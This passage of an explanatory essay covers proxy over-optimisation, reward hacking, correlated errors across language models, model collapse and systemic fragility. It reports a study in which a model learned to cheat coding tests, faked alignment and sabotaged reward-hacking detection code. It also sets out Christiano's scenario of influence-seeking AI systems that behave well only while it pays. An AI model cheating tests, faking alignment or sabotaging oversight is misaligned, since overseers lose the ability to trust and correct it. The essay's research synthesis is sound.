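In one example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower. Out of 30,000, it picked a wordy answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly higher than the sponge. Most people would surely disagree. The gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment can't measure errors that the two models share.

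Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons matters. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Optimising further than $\ln M$ gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. The formula fitted their results well, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

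*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes that the best possible gain follows the square root of the divergence, and treats that formula as only an upper bound. It agrees that a less accurate reward model and a weaker penalty for drifting make things worse. The rise and fall itself seems robust. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it remarkably consistent across model sizes and training methods, including methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model.

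Averaging several reward models helps, and *Theoretical Limits* proves this for its own setting. But Aouad and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that averaging reduces the problem without eliminating it. Averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share.

It is unclear whether more capable chatbots make the problem worse. In the original experiments, chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises other, conflicting results. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In another, more capable agents often exploited a badly specified reward, getting a higher measured score but a lower true one.

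### Go programs that lose to odd play

The best programs for the board game Go learn by playing themselves millions of times, and they are scored on whether they win, which is exactly what they are meant to do. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in more than 97% of games, although KataGo was playing at a level above any human. The opponent won by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, which led it to blunder, rather than by playing Go well. The same approach worked on other leading programs, and people could learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

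The program had gained vast experience by playing against itself, but only of opponents that played roughly as it did. It was trained on the right measure, but under too narrow a range of conditions.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training the program on the kind of position that had caused trouble, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained specifically to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples but had not fully learned what those examples had in common.

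A human opponent would almost never play this way by accident, and the programs are still far stronger than any professional in normal games. The weakness matters little to a student who wants a practice partner, but a similar one would be serious in a system that someone has a reason to attack, such as a fraud detector.

### Does training on checkable answers narrow a model?

Since about 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that must pass tests. Before this training starts, the model has already learned from a huge amount of text and can approach a problem in many ways, and it could lose some of that variety during the training.

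Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. They counted how many problems a model solved at least once in $k$ attempts, a measure known as pass@k. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given many. They concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and that the trained models no longer found some rarer solutions.

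To see how this can happen, suppose a model faces 70 easy problems and 30 hard ones. Before training, each attempt has a 40% chance of solving an easy problem and a 2% chance of solving a hard one. Training raises the chance for easy problems to 90%, but the model now relies on methods that suit those problems, and the chance for hard ones falls to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training |
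|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 63% |
| 10 | 75% | 70% |
| 200 | 99% | 75% |

The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, but someone who is looking for a proof and has a program that can check each attempt might prefer the original.

Pass@k has a weakness of its own, because a model that guesses may eventually get the right number. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. By that standard, the trained models kept an advantage over the base models even when both had many attempts.

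Other researchers changed the training. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and limited how far it could drift at each stage. The trained model beat the original even when both were given many attempts, and it solved some problems that the original never solved. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) gave extra reward for correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce, which also improved success over many attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed therefore seems to come from a common way of training rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

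*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers pick examples for a model to imitate, keeping only the highest-scoring answers to each prompt can also make the model permanently lose other valid kinds of answer. Choosing from a larger pool of answers doesn't prevent this and may make it worse. Keeping several randomly chosen answers preserves the variety, though Amin and colleagues don't claim that this is best when the only aim is the highest reward.

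Models trained heavily on checkable answers have become much more capable since 2025, so any narrowing has not stopped progress. We can't infer the effect of reinforcement learning alone from this progress, because developers were also improving the base models and the training data.

### When cheating on tests spreads

A model trained to write code can produce a program that passes its tests without doing its job, for example by ending early in a way that the test system records as a success. If the training reward depends only on the tests, the model learns to write such programs more often. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

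*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that the damage can spread well beyond programming tests. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that were open to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

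They then gave it ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks with software tools. A developer who tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

Preventing the cheating prevented the wider harm, and more varied safety training also helped. The most surprising remedy was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated, but most of its other bad behaviour disappeared. A likely explanation is that cheating taught the model something general about how to behave only when it was against instructions.

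The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the study shows that such spread is possible but not how common it is. The spread makes this case different from the usual account of a bad proxy. A bus driver who skips stops to arrive on time probably doesn't start stealing from the ticket machine, so a manager can correct the measure and expect the rest of the driver's work to be sound. Correcting this model's tests afterwards would not have been enough.

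### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers also use public benchmarks to guide their work, and flaws in these can favour some models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model has to write a fix for each problem, which counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The best models were scoring close to 80%, and companies routinely quoted their scores when they released new models.

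In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting this score. Landgrebe and Smith recount that its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected fixes that worked. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the public problems and solutions had ended up in their training data.

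The two faults reinforce each other. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If a correct fix failed on all of them, a perfectly competent programmer would score about 84%. A model that remembered the official solutions could score higher, because those solutions pass even the faulty tests. So as scores approach the top, further gains may increasingly reflect memory instead of skill. A rise from 20% to 60% is much harder to explain by memory.

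A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, was designed to make memorising harder. Leading models at first scored only about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith treat this gap as evidence that the older scores were inflated, but acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder. In December 2025, about three months after the new test appeared, OpenAI reported a much higher score of 55.6% for its model GPT-5.2, although a company's score for its own model can partly reflect the software it builds around the model.

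To test whether a model's score reflects memory of the problems or their difficulty, researchers could write new problems after its training has finished, match them to the old ones in length and difficulty, and give the model both sets. They would still need experienced programmers to check that the tests accept every working fix.

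## When many organisations steer by the same measures

Several companies quoted their scores on SWE-bench Verified, so its flaws could mislead all of them at once. Organisations that rely on the same measure or adviser tend to be wrong at the same time, which can make a group fragile even if each member is sound. For example, a decision that makes one bank safer can also make it more like its rivals.

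### Two banks and two assets

*Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines what happens when banks protect themselves by diversifying, or spreading their money over several assets. The simplest case has two banks and two assets.

Suppose two banks each invest 100 in farm loans, shipping loans or both, and a bank fails if it loses more than 10. Each year, each type of loan has an 8% chance of losing 16% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other. A bank that holds only one type fails in either case, so its risk of failure is 10% a year. If one bank holds only farm loans and the other only shipping loans, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1%.

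Now suppose each bank puts half its money into each asset. A 16% loss on one asset costs a bank 8% of its money, so it survives. A 40% loss costs it 20%, so it fails, and so does the other bank, because it holds the same assets. The middle row of the table gives the results. In the other rows, the chance of a loss is still 10%, but how often a loss is severe varies.

| Chance of a 16% loss, and of a 40% loss | One bank fails: specialised | One bank fails: diversified | Both fail: specialised | Both fail: diversified |
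|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 8%, 2% | 10% | 4.6% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 0%, 10% | 10% | 19% | 1% | 19% |

If severe losses never happen, diversification makes each bank safer without making the system riskier. If every loss is severe, diversification is bad for everyone. When only some losses are severe, diversifying cuts each bank's own risk by more than half, but both banks are almost five times as likely to fail together.

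If one bank fails, the other can take over much of its business, but if both fail, farmers and shipowners may have nowhere to borrow. In the middle row, a regulator should prefer specialised banks if losing both costs society more than five times as much as losing one. The regulator's dilemma is that specialising would more than double each bank's own risk of failure, so no bank would choose it for itself.

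More kinds of asset allow a compromise. With four independent assets, each bank could hold two that the other doesn't. Its own risk would still be 4.6%, but the chance of both failing would be only 0.2%. Each bank would still be tempted to spread its money over all four, because that would cut its own risk to 2.1%. If both did so, the chance of both failing would rise to 2.1%.

Haldane and the ecologist May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, describe something similar before the financial crisis of 2007–08. New financial instruments were meant to optimise returns for individual institutions, and hardly anyone considered their possible effect on the stability of the whole system. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that diversification became harmful in their network model once about 2% of shocks came from a heavy-tailed distribution.

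Whether an industry is in this position is a factual question. *A simulation of the insurance industry* warns that insurers with similar investments could worsen a crisis by selling them at the same time, but it also cites researchers who consider systemic risk unlikely under modern insurance regulation.

### When firms share a better algorithm

Similar banks do worse than different ones only in a bad year, but organisations that share an algorithm can make worse decisions even in normal conditions, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

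In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm gets its ranking from either an algorithm or its own human evaluator, and the two evaluators' errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. An evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. For the algorithm the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the excellent candidate whenever it ranks her last, which is 15% of the time. If they use separate evaluators, they miss her only when both evaluators misjudge her, which happens 12% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her:

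| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the candidate, instead of the 44% it would have if neither used it. The two firms would do best together if only one used it, because one of them would then hire her 91% of the time.

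Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two assumptions besides this set-up. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. For any level of human accuracy, there is then a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though this leaves them jointly worse off.

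These assumptions hold with three candidates and bell-curve errors, but not in every case. Under another common model of ranking, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and errors with a somewhat heavier tail, firms can even do better by sharing a ranking than by using separate ones of equal accuracy. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are modest, about 4% in one example and a fraction of a percent in another with three firms. Everyone gains if the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, which in the hiring example happens once it ranks the excellent candidate last less than 12% of the time.

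*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) puts a limit on the damage. If no candidate has negative value and every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order, then for any number of firms, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. The paper calls this result reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half, and there is no guarantee if the rankings are badly biased.

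### How often language models make the same mistake

Choosing a different AI model from its rivals may not protect a firm from this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would also tend to agree on those.

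Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people were probably unsuitable, and good human recruiters might all have rejected them too. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that similar rankings can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive several offers can choose between them.

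Developers increasingly use several models as judges of other models' answers, on the assumption that a majority will be more reliable than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how independent such judges are. Judges with correlated errors, like fields with correlated yields, offer less protection than their number suggests, so the researchers calculated how many independent judges would provide about as much information as each group. On 400 pairs of answers with known preferences, they found:

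| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models that anyone can download | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors overlap so much that they count as fewer than one and a half independent judges. Adding weaker judges made the errors more independent, but the vote was slightly less accurate than with the best three alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group's vote was more accurate than that of the best three (71.3% against 68.0%). So a developer has to balance independence against accuracy and test the result.

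Faulty reference answers can make such correlations look larger than they are. Suppose three judges each make real errors on 5% of questions, independently of one another, but 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Judges who answer those questions correctly will all be marked wrong, and the measured correlation between the judges' errors will be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the reference answers hardly change the correlation for the small models, but the best models make so few mistakes that the same errors would change it more.

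*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a paper written at a company, reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could solve those problems. Chen would have expected only about 2.1% from the correlations between pairs of models, but such correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time and any two of them err independently, all three may be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

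Two other tests show that how often models fail together depends on the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Part of the majority vote's shortfall must come from giving weaker models an equal vote. By contrast, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had less correlated failures when writing code.

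Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. But he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Spiro also found no sign that models had influenced people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, but his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

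### Similar answers and copies of copies

Models can also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71 to 82%, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored 10 to 20%.

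Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because answers to the same request are about 70% similar even when they express clearly different ideas. The original pairs were still two to three times as likely as these to score above 80%. In their own test, 80.5% of metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people would make it today. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike. This is the better evidence that using many different models won't restore the variety that many different people provide.

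The similarity could grow if models are trained on each other's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. The quality fell steadily. Given the start of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

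When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of a text, and each new model learns from a 1,000-word sample of the last model's output and copies the sample's word frequencies perfectly. The word has a 37% chance of being missing from the first sample, and once missing, it never returns. After ten generations, the chance that it has gone is about 84%.

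But the models collapse because each generation is trained without the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it, the damage was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, and the models did not collapse. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth generation's error is ten times the first's. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.65 times that of the first generation.

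Developers have no reason to delete their old data, so runaway collapse looks avoidable. Finding new text that people wrote themselves is harder. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online for comparison, they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, so they gave up on using them.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that a whole society could go wrong by pursuing what it can measure. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it helps most when people can quickly measure success. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

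His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems make people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, and less so at others.
2. Companies and governments that use such systems gain power over those that don't.
3. People notice the harm and correct the measures, which works for a while.
4. As society becomes more complex, making corrections also comes to depend on AI systems trained on easily measured goals.
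5. People gradually lose the ability to influence where society is heading.

Much of this is about a society's direction more than its fragility. A country might withstand droughts and bank failures well while its institutions moved further and further from what its citizens want. Its resilience would then make the problem harder to fix, as it does in a dictatorship.

The second half of the essay does concern fragility. Christiano worries that training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so helps them keep that influence. In a war, a natural disaster or some other crisis, many of these systems might stop cooperating at about the same time, and a society that relied on them everywhere might be unable to recover. This scenario depends on further assumptions about how AI systems behave, so evidence for the first half of the essay would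 not be enough to establish it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a different reason why institutions might stop serving people in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, competition would push institutions to rely on them, and people would lose an influence that no constitution mentions, which they have because institutions need them.

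Workers at Caterpillar could put pressure on the company by working to rule, but the few people employed at a fully automated factory could not. Scott thought that the great disasters he described required a civil society too weak to resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that civil society could become weak without any dictator attacking it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the votes and legal rights people would still have may not make up for influence they lose elsewhere, because the different parts of society affect each other. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their money on lobbying, and AI-written media could shape what voters ask for.

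The weakest premise seems to be that institutions mainly serve the people they need. Rich countries spend a lot on pensioners, few of whom work. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to grow old, so this example also shows how much depends on politics. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a closer comparison because their governments need less tax from citizens. Many are undemocratic, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least in a country whose economy still needs its workers.

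### Could competition, voters or better measures prevent this?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's argument on the grounds that people already employ agents who know more than they do. He argued that economic research on such arrangements gives little reason to expect people to lose much more as their agents become smarter, especially when agents compete. In *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson concluded that this research provides little evidence either way, partly because it relies on models in which people can enforce their contracts.

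Competition helps most where customers can tell who served them well. A restaurant with bad food loses its customers within weeks. But if an AI adviser makes people feel well informed without informing them, its competitors have a reason to do the same. Competition can also weaken protection, as it did in Bouchaud's model of firms that keep cutting their stocks.

Another objection is that people will have time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people keep control of it. They argue that poorly controlled systems will often be too unreliable to make business sense, and that laws can require control where markets don't. If AI spreads that slowly, voters, courts and regulators could respond to one problem before the next arrives. However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument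 doesn't depend on sudden change. In their account, each step towards relying less on people may be profitable and lawful. A court has no grounds to overturn a lawful step, and it can't make a company need its workers.

Better measurement would answer part of Christiano's concern. Wheat breeders learned to select for disease resistance as well as yield, and AI systems might help measure goals that couldn't be measured before, for instance by summarising thousands of patients' accounts of their care. But if a hospital's managers used these summaries to set bonuses, staff would have a reason to influence what patients wrote. Someone would have to keep checking the summaries against what patients say in person.

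### Evidence that would help

Both arguments predict gaps that researchers could look for. If Christiano is right, measured results should increasingly diverge from independent checks in fields that adopt AI quickly. For example, police figures for reported crime could fall while surveys asking people whether they have been victims show no change. If the two kinds of figure keep moving together, that would be evidence against his argument.

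Researchers could test the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* by comparing places where automation reduced the need for workers early with similar places where it did so later. They would check whether wages, public services and political rights then got worse, and whether elections reversed the decline. A fall in wages alone would be weak evidence, because the argument is about the loss of influence, and new machines have lowered some people's wages before without a lasting loss of political power.

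Courts and public agencies could also record how often people challenge automated decisions, how long corrections take and whether those corrections change later decisions. A government that still makes a few decisions each year without the automated system could compare them with the rest. If it waits to make this comparison until every office uses the same system, it may have no independent judgements left to use.

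## How much slack and variety to keep

A government that still makes a few decisions without the shared automated system has to pay people every year who know how to make them, although their independence may matter in only one year out of twenty. Spare stock, second suppliers and mixed forests also have regular costs and occasional benefits, so how much of them to keep depends on what they cost and how often they help.

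Take a factory that loses £1 million for every day it stands idle. Holding one more day's worth of parts costs £5,000 a year in storage and interest. In any year there is a 5% chance that deliveries stop. Half of these stoppages last more than 5 days, and a tenth last more than 20. If the factory has $s$ days of parts, another day's worth helps only when a stoppage lasts longer than $s$ days. On average it pays to add that day as long as

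$$p\,G(s)\,L>h ,$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of a stoppage, $G(s)$ the share of stoppages longer than $s$ days, $L$ the loss per idle day and $h$ the yearly cost of a day's stock. At 5 days the left side is £25,000, five times the cost. At 20 days it has fallen to £5,000, so the factory should stop there. If the chance of a stoppage were 1% instead of 5%, 5 days' stock would be enough.

This rule maximises average profit, which suits an owner who can absorb any single loss and has good records of past stoppages. A supermarket can use it to decide how much bread to bake, since it gets a new result every day and no single day matters much.

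The rule is a poor guide when one loss can end the business, as it could for the farmer who would have to sell the land after a blight. That farmer could first set a limit on the chance of ruin, then look for the highest average within it. The limit has to be strict, because a 1% chance of ruin each year becomes a 26% chance over thirty years.

If nobody knows how likely a long stoppage is, the owner can still work out how often one would have to happen to justify holding more stock. Going from 5 to 20 days of stock costs the factory another £75,000 a year and saves £15 million in any stoppage longer than 20 days. The extra stock pays for itself if such stoppages happen more than once in 200 years. Two managers who disagree about whether to expect one every 20 years or every 80 can still agree to buy the parts.

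### Three ways to stop short of the optimum

In *robust optimisation*, designers give each uncertain quantity a range and look for the best design that works across all those ranges, much as engineers do for machines in robust control. In a survey, Bertsimas and two colleagues (2011) contrast this with stochastic optimisation, which starts from a probabilistic description of the uncertainty.

Preparing for every quantity to take its worst value at once can be very expensive. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) lets the designer choose how many quantities, $\Gamma$, may do so. For example, a hospital might have $n=100$ machines that each draw between 8 and 12 kilowatts, with an average of 10. The hospital needs $1000+2\Gamma$ kilowatts to cover any $\Gamma$ machines at their maximum while the rest draw 10. If the machines vary independently and symmetrically around 10, the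 chance of a shortfall is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$.

| Machines at their maximum ($\Gamma$) | Capacity (kW) | Extra capacity | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,040 | 4% | At most 14% |
| 30 | 1,060 | 6% | At most 1.1% |
| 40 | 1,080 | 8% | At most 0.03% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 20% | None |

The price of robustness is the performance or money the designer gives up to get it, which here is the cost of the extra capacity. An extra 8% gives almost as much safety as an extra 20%. But the formula assumes that the machines' power draws vary independently. If a heatwave makes all the machines work harder at once, only 1,200 kilowatts is safe, and even that isn't enough if each machine can draw 15 kilowatts.

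The American economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He was thinking mainly of people with limited time and information, but a modest target also lets people choose options that hold up better in bad conditions. Suppose one crop yields $10-0.4h$ tonnes when rainfall is $h$% below normal, and another yields $8-0.1h$. A farmer who needs 6 tonnes can rely on the first crop until rainfall is 10% below normal, and on the second until it is 20% below. A farmer who needs 9 tonnes can't rely on the second crop even in normal rainfall. The first crop is safer for anyone who needs more than about 7.3 tonnes, so farmers have to know how much they need before they can tell which crop is safer.

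*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) analyses a related rule for rating actions by a chosen percentile of their possible results. The most cautious version judges each action by its worst case. In the earlier comparison of crops, A yielded 10 but failed in 5% of years, and B always yielded 8. A farmer who judges crops by their tenth-worst year in a hundred would plant A, while one who uses the second-worst would plant B. The rule doesn't need an average, but the choice of percentile can change which action ranks highest.

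Satisficing doesn't rule out terrible methods of reaching the target. This matters for AI systems, which may find methods that nobody considered. *New paper* (2015), a post by the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The post announces Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantiliser*, which she published in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a set of actions that people trust on the whole, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks them by the measure and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

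If an action has probability $\gamma(a)$ in the trusted set, the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c].$$

In the table, trusted actions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One in 10,000 is a hidden disaster, and it happens to have the highest score.

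| How the system chooses | Average score | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all trusted actions | 50 | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | 95 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 99.5 | 1% |
| The highest score | 100 | 100% |

Choosing from the top tenth brings 90% of the possible gain at a small risk, but a system that made 1,000 such choices would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The guarantee also offers little protection if the trusted actions are dangerous, for example if ordinary traders often cause crashes.

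Letting a reward model pick the best of a chatbot's $n$ answers gives a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's, though *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction, describes quantilizers as only theoretical so far. Picking this way can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before, so with ten answers the expected hidden harm rises at most tenfold. With 30,000 answers, the limit is too loose to be very reassuring.

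### The Aisin fire

Toyota is famous for *just-in-time* production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them. On the morning of 1 February 1997, a fire at a factory of Aisin Seiki, one of Toyota's main suppliers, destroyed almost all the equipment for making a brake valve about the size of a cigarette packet. The factory was the only source of this valve for nearly all Toyota's vehicles, and Toyota had about two days' stock.

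Toyota had knowingly accepted some of this risk. CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire* reports that Toyota's head of production control described relying on a single supplier, with almost no stock, as a "calculated risk" that kept prices low because Aisin could produce on a large scale. But Toyota acknowledged that it had not included fire in the calculation.

On the Monday, Toyota stopped 20 of its 30 assembly lines, and over the next two days nearly all of them were idle. For *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) interviewed managers at six of the companies involved. Sixty-two firms agreed to make valves, including a sewing-machine maker that had never made a car part. Most had no experience with this valve, and Aisin's drawings left out details that a newcomer needed. Aisin's know-how was also of limited use because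 it concerned special machines that had burned, so the other firms had to work out how to make the valve on general-purpose machines. Some made their own drills. Engineers at Denso, a large supplier, solved many of the problems, and Aisin shared the solutions at special meetings.

Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, delivered its first valve within three days. Assembly plants began to reopen on 6 February, and by 10 February Toyota's group was making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, close to the planned 15,500. The firms had started work without agreeing on payment. Aisin later covered their direct expenses, and Toyota gave its main suppliers a total of more than 15 billion yen.

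Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that just-in-time production had helped build the skills behind this recovery. With little stock, a small fault soon stops the line, so workers and suppliers get constant practice at solving problems together. This is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of similar firms with more stock. The suppliers also had strong reasons to help, since many were losing millions of yen a day and none wanted to offend Toyota.

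Toyota's network had little stock, but it had other kinds of slack. Denso freed about 40 general-purpose machines by sending other work elsewhere, and Toyota could lend hundreds of staff and pay for overtime. The fire had also left the other suppliers' factories intact. Improvising would have been much harder after an earthquake that damaged many of them at once.

The recovery was impressive, but more stock would have helped. Isuzu, which had five days' worth of valves, avoided a shutdown by giving priority to models that didn't need them. Nishiguchi and Beaudet estimated the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen. The factory made 32,500 valves a day, at no more than 1,400 yen each, so ten extra days' stock would have been worth at most about 455 million yen. At 20% of its value a year, holding that stock would have cost up to 91 million yen annually. If it prevented a loss of 20 billion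 yen, it would have paid for itself provided such fires happened more often than about once every 220 years.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet reply that a car has more than 30,000 parts and that a reserve of every one would cost too much. A rough calculation supports them. If each car contains a million yen's worth of parts, ten days' stock of everything for 15,500 cars a day is worth 155 billion yen. Holding it would cost 31 billion yen a year, which equals the total cost of the fire. There is a better case for holding extra stock of a few parts that are cheap, come from one factory and are made on machines that take months to replace. The valve met all three conditions before the fire.

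### Shortages that improvisation couldn't solve

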